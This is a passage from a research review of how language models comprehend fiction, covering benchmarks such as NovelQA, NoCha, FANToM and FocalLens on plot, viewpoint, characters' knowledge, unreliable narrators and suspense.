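| Relation | 7.2% | 38.4% |
| Times | 20.1% | 22.4% |

Counting explains much of the model's low multi-hop score, so that score alone does not show that the model cannot connect distant events. NovelQA's "times" questions are about how often something happens, not when. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) cite one about how many times a character named Bran has jumped off something and run, and object that such questions require adding up explicit mentions rather than reasoning about what the text implies. If all the "times" questions are multi-hop, as seems likely, they make up more than half of that category,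 and the model scores about 41% on the remaining multi-hop questions, still well below its single-hop score but much closer to it.

None of the labels refers to viewpoint, withheld information, the order of events or their causes. A plot question could involve any of these, but a plot score of 67% doesn't show which. Across all of NovelQA, the larger Qwen3 model scored 52% when it read the text directly and 60% with the outline.

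### Pairs of true and false claims

Karpinska and colleagues built a test called NoCha (short for "a novel challenge") from books that models were unlikely to have seen. It covers 67 books, averaging 127,000 tokens, and all but four came out in 2023 or 2024. The researchers recruited people who had already read recent novels and asked them to write pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character, which produced 1,001 pairs. A sample pair on the NoCha website concerns a character in Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that she fails to work out how to reproduce a certain kind of portal despite her skills, and the false claim is that her skills enable her to work it out.

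The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and it gets credit for a pair of claims only if it judges both correctly. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and a model that calls every claim false scores zero. New readers of six of the books checked 152 claims and agreed with the original labels on 148 (97%).

OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best score in 2024, judging both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs. It judged 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones correctly. If its two judgements in each pair had been unrelated, it would have been right about both in 0.775 × 0.759, or about 59%, of pairs. A model that understood the event behind a pair should do better, because the same knowledge is enough to judge both claims. GPT-4o did slightly worse, which suggests that in some pairs it gave the same verdict on both claims.

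Some of the claims involve perspective, revelation and cause at once. In Benjamin Stevenson's mystery *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*, a publisher called Wyatt apologises to the narrator, Ernest. One true claim is that he apologises because he believes the author McTavish gave Ernest a bad review. The book implies this reason without stating it. The reader later learns that Ernest's agent was behind the review. GPT-4o used this discovery to reject the claim, even though the claim was about what Wyatt believed at the time.

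Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made the opposite error with Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, rejecting a true claim that a missing woman, Emily, was pregnant with John's child. For much of the book, either of two men could be the father, but late in the story John confesses that he is the heroine's grandfather. Gemini rejected the claim because the father's identity was uncertain, so it had either missed the confession or failed to connect it to Emily's pregnancy.

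Another claim about Stevenson's mystery is directly about when information is revealed. According to it, the narrator gives no hint of how the first victim dies until chapter 11. The claim is false, because he mentions early on that a drink with the victim inspired the book, and the victim dies of poison. GPT-4o correctly called the claim false, but as evidence it cited a bloody handprint and a dripping weapon from the prologue, which come from a passage about what mystery novels usually contain. Karpinska and colleagues checked the explanations for correctly judged claims in seven books and found errors in 17% of those from Claude 3 Opus, 22% of those from GPT-4o and 66% of those from Gemini 1.5 Flash.

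NoCha does not label claims by the ability they test, so readers cannot calculate separate scores for perspective or cause from the published results. For 121 pairs, annotators recorded how much of the book a reader needs. One or two sentences were enough for 12% of these pairs, 40% needed a continuous passage, and 48% required reasoning over the whole book. The leading commercial models of 2024 averaged 60%, 48% and 42% on these groups. Pairs that required more of the book were harder, but it is unclear why. A claim about a late revelation, for example, requires a model both to find distant passages and to reinterpret the earlier one, and either demand could explain the errors.

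More recent NoCha scores are hard to compare with these. *ClueWeaver* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60.4% for GPT-5 nano. It appears to score each claim separately, so guessing would score 50%. A model that judged 64.9% of claims correctly could have got both claims right in anywhere from 30% to 65% of pairs, depending on how its errors were spread across pairs. GPT-4o's per-claim score in 2024 was about 77%, but the newer figures don't show whether models have improved, because they come from small, cheap models.

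### What models remember about famous books

A model trained on a novel may answer questions about it without using the text supplied in the test. It may also have been trained on the novel's Wikipedia page, study guides and reviews. This is a particular problem for NarrativeQA, because annotators wrote its questions and reference answers from Wikipedia summaries. If a summary contains a mistake, a model that repeats the mistake can even score higher than a careful reader of the book.

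Bonomo and colleagues tested whether models were answering from memory by giving seven of them only the title of each book in LiteraryQA. Any success beyond guesswork then comes from memory. Subtracting the title-only score from the full-text score would give only a rough measure of what the text contributed, because a model may need a few pages of the book to recall the rest.

Changing the names does not reliably solve the problem. ∞Bench, another test with long texts, replaces the main characters' names in well-known novels. When Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from these altered novels, it recognised the originals and identified the replacements. NovelQA instead keeps its answers private, which prevents models from memorising them, but most of the novels are freely available online.

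The same doubt affects more literary tasks. Thai and Iyyer (2025) gave models the full text of works such as *The Great Gatsby* and a piece of criticism with a quotation removed, then asked them to supply the missing passage. Someone who understood the critic's argument could search the text for a line that fits it. A model might also succeed because it had memorised the critic's essay or learned which lines critics often quote.

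Memory probably inflates scores for some abilities more than others. Plot summaries and reviews discuss who did what and why, and often give away the ending, so remembering them helps most with questions about events and causes. If a model's training data included discussion of a famous detective novel, naming the murderer doesn't show that the model followed the clues. Summaries less often record whose perceptions a given paragraph follows, or in which chapter the reader first learns a fact. Questions about these would be harder to answer from memory, but the question-answering sets contain very few of them.

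Using new books avoids the problem only for a while. NoCha's novels were recent in 2024, but the training data for a 2026 model may include reviews, summaries or copies of them. Karpinska and colleagues therefore planned to keep adding new titles, and did not release most of the claims.

General knowledge can also help, even with an unfamiliar book. The commercial models that Karpinska and colleagues tested judged 56% of pairs correctly for historical fiction, 47% for contemporary fiction and 39% for speculative fiction, where the author invents some or all of the world. The researchers suggest that models rely on existing knowledge of the real world. The speculative novels were also longer on average, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the models did better on historical novels than on the shorter contemporary ones.

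### What a summary has to get right

A model writing a summary has to pick out the important events without a question to guide it. But the quality of a summary also depends on how well the model writes, and Xu and colleagues note that reading researchers have long debated whether summaries alone can measure comprehension.

The most common requirement is faithfulness, meaning that everything in the summary is true of the story. In *StorySumm* (2024), Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues studied how well people and programs can check this. They collected language models' summaries of short stories, marked the errors and explained each one. Any single method of human checking was likely to miss some errors, including ones that seemed obvious once pointed out. No automatic method exceeded 70% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries. Random guessing would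 score 50%.

A summary must cover a story's main events as well as being faithful to it. "Mara walked to the harbour, where a neighbour was mending a net" is faithful to the boat story but useless as a summary. If a model includes the sale, the accusation and the receipt and leaves out the net, it has probably recognised which events had consequences. This is evidence of comprehension, including some grasp of causal structure.

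But the net matters because it gives the reader a reason to doubt Mara, and a summariser who selects events by their consequences will drop it. A faithfulness check can even give a high score to a mistake about viewpoint. A checker would probably accept the statement "The neighbour had always envied the family their boat" because it matches the text almost word for word, even though it presents Mara's opinion as a fact.

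A summary can just as easily lose the order in which a story reveals events. The earlier plot summary of the boat story opened with the sale, which the narrator mentions only at the end. A checker that compares each statement with the story would give the same score whether the summary put the sale first or last. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a summariser that understood the flashback and straightened it out for convenience from one that never noticed the author had withheld the sale.

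Tests of clarity may even favour a summary that retells a story in chronological order from a neutral viewpoint. In *BooookScore* (2023), Chang, Lo and colleagues studied GPT-4's summaries of 100 recently published books. The books were too long for the model to read at once, so it summarised them in parts and then combined the results. The researchers used 1,193 human comments to identify eight kinds of error that make a summary hard to follow, and their score is the share of sentences with none of these errors. One error is a missing causal link, so a summary could lose credit for mentioning that the neighbour left but not why. Another is discontinuity, which includes sudden jumps in time or perspective that a chronological, neutral summary can avoid. The score also depends only on the summary, not the book, so a clear account of events that never happened in the book could score well.

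*Reading Subtext* (2024), by Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether a model understands how a story is told. Writers supplied the researchers with short stories that had never appeared online, so the models could not have memorised them. Some of the stories had scrambled timelines or important meanings that the narrator left unstated. The writers judged the models' summaries of their own stories. They knew which omissions were deliberate and which remarks the reader should doubt, so they were well placed to notice when a summary missed the point.

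GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B each made factual mistakes in more than half of their summaries and struggled to interpret difficult subtext. These models are long out of date, so their error rates should not be taken as typical of current models. Ratings by language models and other automatic scores did not correlate well with the judgements of the people who wrote the stories, so they could not replace those judgements. This finding is more likely to still hold than the error rates.

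## Can models tell whose viewpoint a story takes and which character knows what?

Language models are fairly good at identifying which character's viewpoint a passage follows, and newer models do this better than older ones. They are worse at tracking what each character knows. In tests from early 2026, leading models often predicted that characters would act on facts that only the reader knew, though they made this mistake less often when prompted to consider what the characters knew. There is less evidence on unreliable narrators, and it comes from small or outdated models.

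### Three tasks called "perspective"

Researchers use "perspective" for at least three tasks: naming the narrator's grammatical person ("I" or "she"), identifying the focalization (whose viewpoint the story takes), and working out what each character knows or believes at a given moment. The boat story has a third-person narrator and internal focalization through Mara. When she accuses the neighbour, she does not know that her brother has sold the boat.

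The narrator, the viewpoint and what each character knows can change independently. If Mara told the story herself, "she" would become "I", but the reader would still see the quay through her eyes. If the narrator opened with the brother counting his money, the viewpoint would change, but Mara would know no more about the sale than before.

A model can therefore pass one task and fail another. A program that counts pronouns outside the dialogue would get the grammatical person right without identifying whose viewpoint the story takes. Another model might correctly name Mara as the focal character but, when asked where she will look for the boat on Monday afternoon, answer that she will check her brother's coat, because the text it was given mentions the receipt, which Mara doesn't know about. A third might correctly identify whom Mara suspects and why, but still treat the neighbour's envy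 as a fact stated by an all-knowing narrator.

Grammatical person is the easiest of the three, and recent studies mostly skip it. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* tells models to ignore it when they rate focalization. A legal notice that addresses the reader as "you" should get a low rating, but a text that uses "you" to draw the reader into one person's experience can get a high one.

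### Focalization in sixteen Stephen King novels

Hicke and colleagues took their 256 paragraphs from King novels published between 1975 and 1999, using 16 paragraphs of at least 50 words from each book. The annotators and the larger models received the same instructions, which briefly defined internal, external and zero focalization (the last for an all-knowing narrator). After the first 96 paragraphs, the researchers added a rule that speech in quotation marks counts as external.

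GPT-4o came closest to the agreed labels, with a weighted F1 of 0.85, followed by GPT-4 Turbo with 0.81 and the open model Llama 3.3 70B with 0.79. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method that used only word frequencies and 300 labelled training paragraphs, scored 0.72, slightly better than GPT-3.5. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to label many paragraphs correctly, though the annotators' convention about words such as "saw" and "heard" may have helped the regression.

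GPT-4o was much weaker on zero focalization than its weighted score suggests. Its F1 was 0.36 for zero, compared with 0.89 for internal and 0.85 for external, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.70. Nine of the 17 systems never used the zero label. The published scores imply that about 173 of the paragraphs were internal, 69 external and only 14 zero. A program that always answered "internal" would have a weighted F1 of about 0.55, the same as the weakest of the Flan-T5 models.

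Fourteen paragraphs are too few to show that models cannot recognise an all-knowing narrator. The correct label also depends partly on the length of the excerpt, and a single paragraph gives such a narrator little room to describe two characters' thoughts. Hicke and colleagues avoided longer excerpts partly because a passage that moves from one character's mind to another's could look like zero focalization. But a chapter with an all-knowing narrator may look like a series of passages with internal focalization when it is split into paragraphs.

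GPT-4o agreed with itself across three separate runs (alpha of 0.94) much more than the annotators agreed with one another (0.55 and 0.65). But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, so this consistency doesn't show that its labels were accurate. The figures also don't show whether GPT-4o was as accurate as a trained annotator, because the annotators' alphas measure their agreement before any discussion and the F1 scores compare the model with the labels that came out of that discussion.

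### Several labels for one paragraph

*FocalLens* follows a different theorist, Shlomith Rimmon-Kenan, and has no zero category. Its five categories are:

- *internal*, when the text gives access to a character's perceptions, thoughts or feelings;
- *external*, when it shows the character only through outward behaviour;
- *perceptual*, for what the character sees, hears or otherwise senses;
- *psychological*, for what the character knows or feels;
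- *ideological*, for the character's values and judgements.

Each label applies to one character in one paragraph, so the 300 paragraphs yield about 1,000 cases to label. The opening of the boat story could be labelled internal for Mara and external for the neighbour, who mends his net and looks away. His envy is harder to label because it could be psychological for him, if the narrator is reporting his feelings, or ideological for Mara, if she is judging him.

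*FocalLens* compared ten models, with and without worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had the highest macro-F1, 0.831 with examples and 0.816 without. With examples, GPT-5 scored 0.789, GPT-4.1 scored 0.717 and the small open model GLM4 9B scored 0.460. A debate between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, with GPT-5.6 as referee, did worse than GPT-5.6 alone, because the referee never saw the cases in which the two weaker models agreed on a wrong label.

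The macro-F1 averages the five categories and a sixth label for whether a character has any of them. It cannot be compared with GPT-4o's score on the King novels, because "external" describes a whole paragraph in one study and the treatment of a single character in the other. The steady rise in scores from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 on the same paragraphs is better evidence that models have improved.

### Gold answers when readers disagree

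*FocalLens* interviewed four literary scholars before building its tool, and all four considered the choice between internal and external a matter of interpretation. One of them said, "It is the argument for the tag that is important." The two annotators agreed closely, but both were co-authors of the paper and had first labelled 50 paragraphs and settled their differences. Their agreement shows that two people can apply the same guidelines consistently, though other scholars might still reject those guidelines. The paper describes its scores as agreement with its reference labels rather than literary correctness.

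In Piper and Bagga's study, GPT-4's score could depend heavily on how disagreement among the human coders was handled. One feature was whether a passage lets the reader see the world through the characters' eyes and bodies. All three coders agreed on only four of the ten passages they rated for it. GPT-4's F1 was 0.64 against the majority rating and 1.0 when a match with any coder was enough. For dialogue, where the coders agreed on eight of ten passages, GPT-4 scored 1.0 under both rules. Across all the features, GPT-4 tended to do better where the coders agreed more (a correlation of 0.64).

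A low viewpoint score can therefore be due to the gold answers or to the model, and a single F1 score for the whole set doesn't separate the two. GPT-4o's confidence in the King study gives a faint hint, since the average probability it gave its labels fell from 0.96 where the annotators had agreed to 0.91 where they had not.

### Sally's milk and Linda's dog

What a character knows is usually less open to interpretation. Psychologists call the ability to work out other people's mental states *theory of mind*, and their best-known test of it is a short story. Sally puts something in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it? Someone who answers "the box" has confused their own knowledge with Sally's. Early tests for language models used many such stories, generated from templates.

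*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations instead of narratives, because narratives often reveal the answer with a remark such as "Carlos did not see this". A language model wrote the 256 conversations, and people checked them. In one, Kailey goes for coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model being tested has to say what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, who could name the breed, and who knows it.

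At the time, models often answered one such question correctly but missed another about the same fact. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.90 on yes-or-no questions about who knew something. But even with step-by-step reasoning, it got every type of question about the same piece of information right in only 26.6% of cases, compared with 87.5% for human volunteers. Kim and colleagues also found that some models with better scores on plain factual questions did worse on questions about beliefs. These models tended to repeat the fact, even when the question was about someone who had missed it.

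OpenToM, a 2024 test, went back to stories and gave the characters explicit personalities or preferences (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind*). It kept the moved object from the Sally story. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the moved object makes the task too easy, because the model only has to choose between the two locations mentioned in the text. In many of these tests, a question such as "What does Sally think?" also prompts the model to consider her beliefs.

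Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, found that older models gave far more correct answers about false beliefs when a hint such as "Liam does not know that" came before each event a character had missed. Asking the models to work out for themselves what the character did not know also helped. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on FANToM's false-belief questions from 11% to 58%, compared with 49% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

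### Characters who know too much

Yang and colleagues built a harder test from 500 amateur stories in five genres, including romance and mystery. A program summarised each story, then GPT-5 looked for a fact that one character could not know but would act on if they knew it. If the story contained no such fact, GPT-5 added one. The researchers used these facts in two tasks.

In the first task, the model reads the story up to the crucial moment and predicts what the character will do next. For example, Mark throws a stick for his dog Rufus, who finds a badly injured person deep in the bushes. Mark calls the dog, but Rufus doesn't bring the stick back. The model must predict whether Mark will look for Rufus or call an ambulance. The right answer is that he will look for Rufus, because he can't see the injured person.

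For the second task, GPT-5 rewrote the crucial event so that the character acts on knowledge they could not have, and changed as little else as possible. In the boat story, for example, Mara might confront her brother about the sale on Monday morning. Human annotators checked that nothing in the story could explain the character's knowledge and removed any statement that the character lacked it. They revised about 40% of the items. The model being tested then reads one of the 500 flawed or 500 original stories, decides whether it is consistent and, if not, marks the faulty sentences.

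The table gives results for some of the models and for two human participants. The localisation score is the number of words in both the model's selection and the faulty passage, divided by the number in either. A model scores 0 on a flawed story if it accepts the story.

| | Next action | Sound stories accepted | Flawed stories caught | Both kinds together | Localisation in flawed stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
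| Humans | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on the next action and on the two kinds of story combined. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o accepted nearly every story, while Gemini 3 Pro found fault with most of the sound ones. Yang and colleagues also report an overall localisation score, but it is misleading because accepting a sound story earns full marks. A program that accepted every story would score 0.50, slightly more than GPT-4o.

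Humans were clearly better than Claude at predicting the next action. They also scored eight points higher at detecting flawed stories, but this lead is less certain because the participants answered only 50 questions per task, too few to establish a gap of that size. Humans were also better at finding the fault. When Claude rejected a flawed story, the text it selected overlapped the faulty passage by about 0.63 on average, compared with about 0.87 for humans.

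Telling the models to consider what the characters knew raised accuracy by an average of 14.8 points on the next action and 12.6 points on detection. The best model reached 85% on the next action, still below the 92% that humans reached without the reminder. Most of the models could evidently take the characters' knowledge into account but often didn't do so unprompted. Even GPT-5, which helped to write the questions, got only 58% of the next actions right.

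Part of the explanation may be that the models were predicting the plot. Writers usually include a detail like an injured stranger in the bushes for a reason, so a model that predicts Mark will call an ambulance may be right about what happens next. This would explain why the reminder helps, but not why models accept a finished story in which a character knows something without any way of having learned it.

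Long texts also made the task harder. Highlighting the relevant events raised every model's localisation score, although Yang and colleagues conclude that it brought no clear improvement. Highlighting both the faulty event and the one that introduced the impossible knowledge raised Gemini's score from 0.47 to 0.73 and GPT-5.4's from 0.12 to 0.30. GPT-5.4 reached 0.61 when it was also told to look for implausible knowledge. Finding the right passage was therefore part of the difficulty, and it accounted for almost all of the difficulty in the questions about long fiction in *Narrative World Model* (2026).

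### Is this story comprehension or social reasoning?

Someone could object that these tests have little to do with reading stories. Kailey's coffee break has no narrator, and a person who had been in the room would face the same questions about what she knew. On this view, a model that fails has trouble working out what people know rather than understanding narrative.

Many stories make no sense to a reader who loses track of who knows what. If Mara already knew about the sale on Monday, her accusation would be a malicious lie instead of a mistake, and the discovery of the receipt would have no point.

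Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence that knowing the story matters too. They wrote 1,035 questions about what characters in classic novels believe, intend, feel and want, based on notes that readers had left in reading apps. Eight people who had doctorates or were working towards them answered 150 of these questions in multiple-choice form, half on books they had read and half on books they hadn't. With an extended excerpt to read, they got 62% right for the familiar books and 49% for the others. On the same questions, GPT-4o scored 42%, OpenAI's o1 43% and DeepSeek-R1 49%.

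The participants presumably had the same social skills whichever book they were reading about, so the 13-point difference probably comes from knowing the characters' histories. Some of that knowledge could have come from films or literature classes. The novels were probably in the models' training data, but the models did no better than people who had not read the books.

The objection is partly right. What Mara knows on the quay is a fact about the story, so it stays the same regardless of the order of narration or whose viewpoint the narrator takes. Only what the reader knows depends on how the author tells the story. A high score on FANToM is therefore weak evidence that a model understands focalization. *STAGE* (2026), a benchmark based on 151 film scripts, keeps a separate record of what is true at each point in the plot and what each character knows by then.

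### Narrators who are mistaken

If Mara told the boat story herself, she would be an unreliable narrator. The critic Wayne Booth introduced the term in 1961 for narrators who depart from the norms of the work they appear in. He meant narrators who are mistaken rather than lying, so one who knowingly covers for a murderer would not count.

Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, follow Booth in leaving out deliberate deception. They collected 817 short first-person texts, of which 499 were excerpts from fiction and the rest blog posts, Reddit posts and hotel reviews. Ten annotators with a background in English literature looked for three signs of unreliability:

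- *Verbal tics*, such as hedging, admitting to a poor memory or getting defensive.
- *Contradiction*, either by another character or by a narrator whose foolish younger self has not changed.
- *A familiar unreliable type*: the naïf, the madman, the rogue or the clown.

Mara could easily pass the first check, because she states her suspicion without hedging, but she would fail the second, because the neighbour denies the theft. An annotator might also call her a naïf, because she doesn't see what is happening in her family.

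The annotators agreed well on all three signs, with kappas between 0.71 and 0.75, but the models did poorly. Brei and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's small o3-mini, with various amounts of training. The best macro-F1 scores were 0.64 for verbal tics, 0.36 for contradiction and 0.31 for types.

The low score for types does not really support Liu and colleagues' inference that the hardest kind of unreliability depends on knowledge from outside the text, because the tasks have different numbers of labels. A model that always gives the same answer can reach a macro-F1 of at most 0.50 on verbal tics (two labels), 0.33 on contradiction (three) and 0.20 on types (five). Relative to these limits, the models did worst on contradiction, where the best of them barely beat a fixed answer.

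In *Reading Subtext*, three models summarized 25 unpublished stories, and the stories' own authors rated the summaries. All three models got lower ratings on the ten stories with unreliable narrators. Claude's average fell from 3.29 out of 4 to 2.89, GPT-4's from 3.45 to 3.28, and Llama 2's from 2.60 to 2.45. With so few stories, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

In one of the mistakes, GPT-4 accepted a narrator's view of another character without question. The narrator, a man who claims to want a small, normal life, meets a woman and thinks she is just like him, then mentions that she loves travelling. GPT-4 wrote that the two share a desire for a simple life, missing that her love of travel casts doubt on the comparison.

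Some stories leave the reader unable to settle whom to believe. *Trust in Stories* examines how people respond to Ryūnosuke Akutagawa's "In a Grove", in which several characters give conflicting accounts of the same death, and whether readers' trust in each character is related to their reading habits and ways of thinking. A test could fairly ask a model which accounts contradict each other, but not which one is true, because that question has no gold answer.

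## Can models follow how a story withholds and reveals information?

Models can partly follow how a story withholds and reveals information. In 2025, the best models did better than five students at solving detective cases from partial evidence, with the solution withheld. Models did worse at judging how suspense rises and falls for human readers, but the models tested were from 2023 and 2024. In a small test in August 2026, newer models kept choosing the same wrong suspects, though an unclear question may explain some of the errors. Much of the other research measures something different, such as how hard a story's ending is to guess. At least one detective benchmark leaves the solution in the text, so a model only has to find it.

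### Before the receipt turns up

A tester could give a model the boat story up to the neighbour's departure and ask how tense or curious readers will be at that point. The model might answer correctly just because it has learned that public accusations make for tense scenes.

The tester could instead ask who took the boat. Nobody can answer "her brother", because the narrator hasn't mentioned a brother yet. Failing to foresee this twist therefore doesn't indicate poor comprehension.

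A better question is what the narrator has left out. An attentive reader can answer that the narrator never shows how the boat left its mooring, and that the only case against the neighbour comes from Mara. A reader can notice this gap without being able to fill it. An experienced reader of detective novels can also guess the murderer by picking the least likely suspect, without following any clues.

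### Counting new words

One way to measure revelation is to track how much the vocabulary changes as a text goes on. Piper, Xu and Kolaczyk (2023), in *Modeling Narrative Revelation*, split about 2,700 contemporary English books into windows of 1,000 words and compared each window with the one before it. Their measure is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

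Here p(x) is word x's share of the current window, q(x) is its share of the previous window, and the sum covers every word in either window. If every word's share stays the same, D is 0.

Imagine a text with only two words, "boat" and "brother". In the previous window, 90% of the words were "boat" and 10% were "brother". In the current window the two are equally common. So p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1), and with logarithms to base 2,

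D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits.

The direction matters. If the windows came in the opposite order, D would be 0.53 bits.

By this measure, fiction introduces less new information than non-fiction, and novels for younger readers introduce less than novels for adults. In an average book, the amount falls slightly, then rises in the last one or two of fifty sections. That rise could come from final disclosures or from an epilogue set somewhere new. Piper and colleagues add that it might even reflect a return to old material, since they compared each window only with the one before it.

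They also concede that the unmasking of a murderer, the most obvious example of revelation, would score low. It may take only one name, which the reader may have already seen hundreds of times. The high score for non-fiction suggests the same weakness, because a history book can introduce new people and places on every page even though nothing has been withheld. Relative entropy measures how quickly the vocabulary changes, which is too different from revelation to test whether a model has understood one.

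### Beliefs that are about to change

The economists Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica started from the audience's beliefs instead. In a 2015 paper, they defined suspense by how much those beliefs are likely to change at the next step, and surprise by how much they have just changed. If b is the probability that a reader gives to the hero's survival, then

suspense = E[(b_next − b_now)²]

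surprise = (b_now − b_before)²

where E means the average over everything that might happen next, weighted by its probability.

Suppose the hero's chances are 0.5, and the next scene will move them to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. Either way the change is 0.4, so suspense is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.16, which is the variance of the reader's next belief. Surprise after the scene will also be 0.16, whichever outcome occurs.

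Suspense and surprise differ more when one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose the reader is 90% sure that the hero will live, and the next scene will reveal whether he does. Suspense is then only 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, while surprise will be 0.01 if he lives and 0.81 if he dies.

Wilmot and Keller's *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation* (2020) adapted these formulas to fiction. It replaced the reader's belief with a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the story so far. At each sentence, a program generated 100 possible next sentences, then estimated how likely each was and how far it would shift the representation. A large expected shift counted as suspense.

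People read amateur stories one sentence at a time and marked whether suspense had risen or fallen. On 100 test stories, the program's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with individual readers' judgments, the same as the average between readers.

This result is impressive for a small model from 2020, but it may have little to do with beliefs. Wilmot and Keller added up each reader's judgements to form a curve, which typically climbed for most of the story before flattening or dipping near the end. A score that rose with every sentence might have matched these curves well too, and none of the simple methods they compared used a sentence's position. In a second experiment on finding the turning points in film synopses, a rule that used only the positions recommended by screenwriting theory did slightly better than the model.

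The instructions to the readers also limit what the result can show. Wilmot and Keller asked readers to take the character's perspective because this made them agree more with each other. But in Brewer and Lichtenstein's sniper example, the reader feels suspense as Charles walks to the window because Charles doesn't know anyone is outside. A reader who took his perspective would not feel that suspense.

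### Guessing the ending a hundred times

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measure tension by how often a model fails to predict the ending. They stop at each sentence between 10% and 99% of the way through a story and have Qwen3-32B, an open model, write 100 possible endings from the text so far. A smaller model then checks each one against the rest of the real story. The "no-rate" is the share of endings that don't match.

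The average no-rate was 0.77 for stories from *The New Yorker* and 0.63 for stories by ten leading language models. The gap was widest in the last fifth of each story, where 61% of guesses about the *New Yorker* stories were still wrong, compared with 22% for the models' stories. Sui and colleagues conclude that language models give away their endings too early.

This may well be true of how models write, but the no-rate does not measure how well they understand what they read. A model that understood the clues better would foresee more endings, which would lower the no-rate. A wrong guess may mean that the author hid something skilfully, that the forecasting model overlooked a clue, or that the ending makes no sense. Sui and colleagues accept that an incoherent story can be unpredictable, and they treat unpredictability as necessary but not sufficient for tension.

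Suspense may not even require uncertainty. Wilmot and Keller introduce the long-running dispute over this question with *Romeo and Juliet*, whose prologue announces that the lovers will die. If the boat story had begun with the sale, a forecaster could easily have predicted that Mara would eventually learn the truth. The no-rate would probably have been lower than for the original, even though the reader would have had more reason to feel suspense.

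The check against human readers is too small to resolve this. Five expert annotators rated how well six machine-written stories sustained tension, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the no-rate. With only six stories, a correlation that large could easily arise by chance. The annotators also found it hard to judge whether an ending matched. Two people agreed on 70.5% of the endings they both judged, and the checking model agreed with the human majority on 68.3%.

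### Language models in suspense experiments

Asking models to rate suspense tests them more directly, because their ratings can be compared with those of people who read the same text. Matlin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Agree with Humans Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?*, repeated four psychological studies with ten open models in place of the human participants. The models ranged from the small Llama 2 7B to DeepSeek-V3. The original studies were:

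- Gerrig and Bernardo (1994), who had students rate passages from a James Bond novel, in versions that made his escape look more or less likely;
- Brewer and Ohtsuka (1988), who collected ratings at five points in each of several American and Hungarian short stories;
- Lehne and Koelsch (2015), who used a shortened version of E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" in 65 segments;
- Delatorre and colleagues (2018), who wrote a story in 12 segments about a boy waiting for a liver transplant. They varied the style, the outcome and whether readers knew the outcome in advance, and found that knowing it reduced suspense.

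The models received nearly the same instructions as the people. In the three studies with segmented stories, the models received one segment at a time, so they couldn't look ahead. The earlier segments and the models' own ratings stayed in the conversation.

The models' ratings were often far from the human averages. Matlin and colleagues then applied an easier standard, checking only whether a model's rating and the human average fell on the same side of the scale's midpoint. By this standard, every model with a reported result was right about every Bond passage. But the human averages for those passages were all above the midpoint, so a program that rated everything suspenseful would also have been right every time.

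The same problem affects two of the other studies. On "The Sandman", Llama 2 7B had an accuracy of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.91, which together imply that it correctly identified almost none of the segments that people found unsuspenseful. Its accuracy was still slightly above the average of 0.81 for all ten models. On the transplant story, it scored 0.68, again without separating suspenseful segments from unsuspenseful ones, and the average was 0.69. Some models did better, with Gemma 2 27B scoring 0.86 and 0.78 on the two stories, but the averages are not evidence that models in general could tell the two kinds of segment apart.

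Models were better at matching the direction of change. Their ratings usually rose and fell with the human ratings from one segment to the next. They were much less reliable where suspense switched between rising and falling. These are probably the most important moments in the story, and a model that merely continues the current trend will get them wrong.

The most informative failures were on passages that sound harmless on their own but raise suspense because of what came before. The models missed the suspense that people noticed in these passages. Matlin and colleagues suspected that the models were rating each segment in isolation, but changing the prompt to ask for suspense "in relation to the storyline so far" made no significant difference.

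### Scrambled stories

Matlin and colleagues also altered the Bond passages and the transplant story in eleven ways. They shuffled sentences, swapped words, replaced words with their opposites, inserted typos and irrelevant remarks, and put the text into a simple cipher. They expected each change to reduce suspense for human readers, because people struggling with the text have less attention left to imagine what might happen. The models' average ratings mostly moved by less than a point. In the transplant story, changing the characters' names or adding distracting sentences sometimes raised the ratings.

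No people rated the altered texts, so the expected drop in ratings is only a prediction, and a doubtful one for some of the changes. Changing the boy's name from Robert to Alex shouldn't make his operation less suspenseful. Another alteration replaced letters with near-identical symbols that a human reader would barely notice. Models are right to keep their ratings steady after changes like these.

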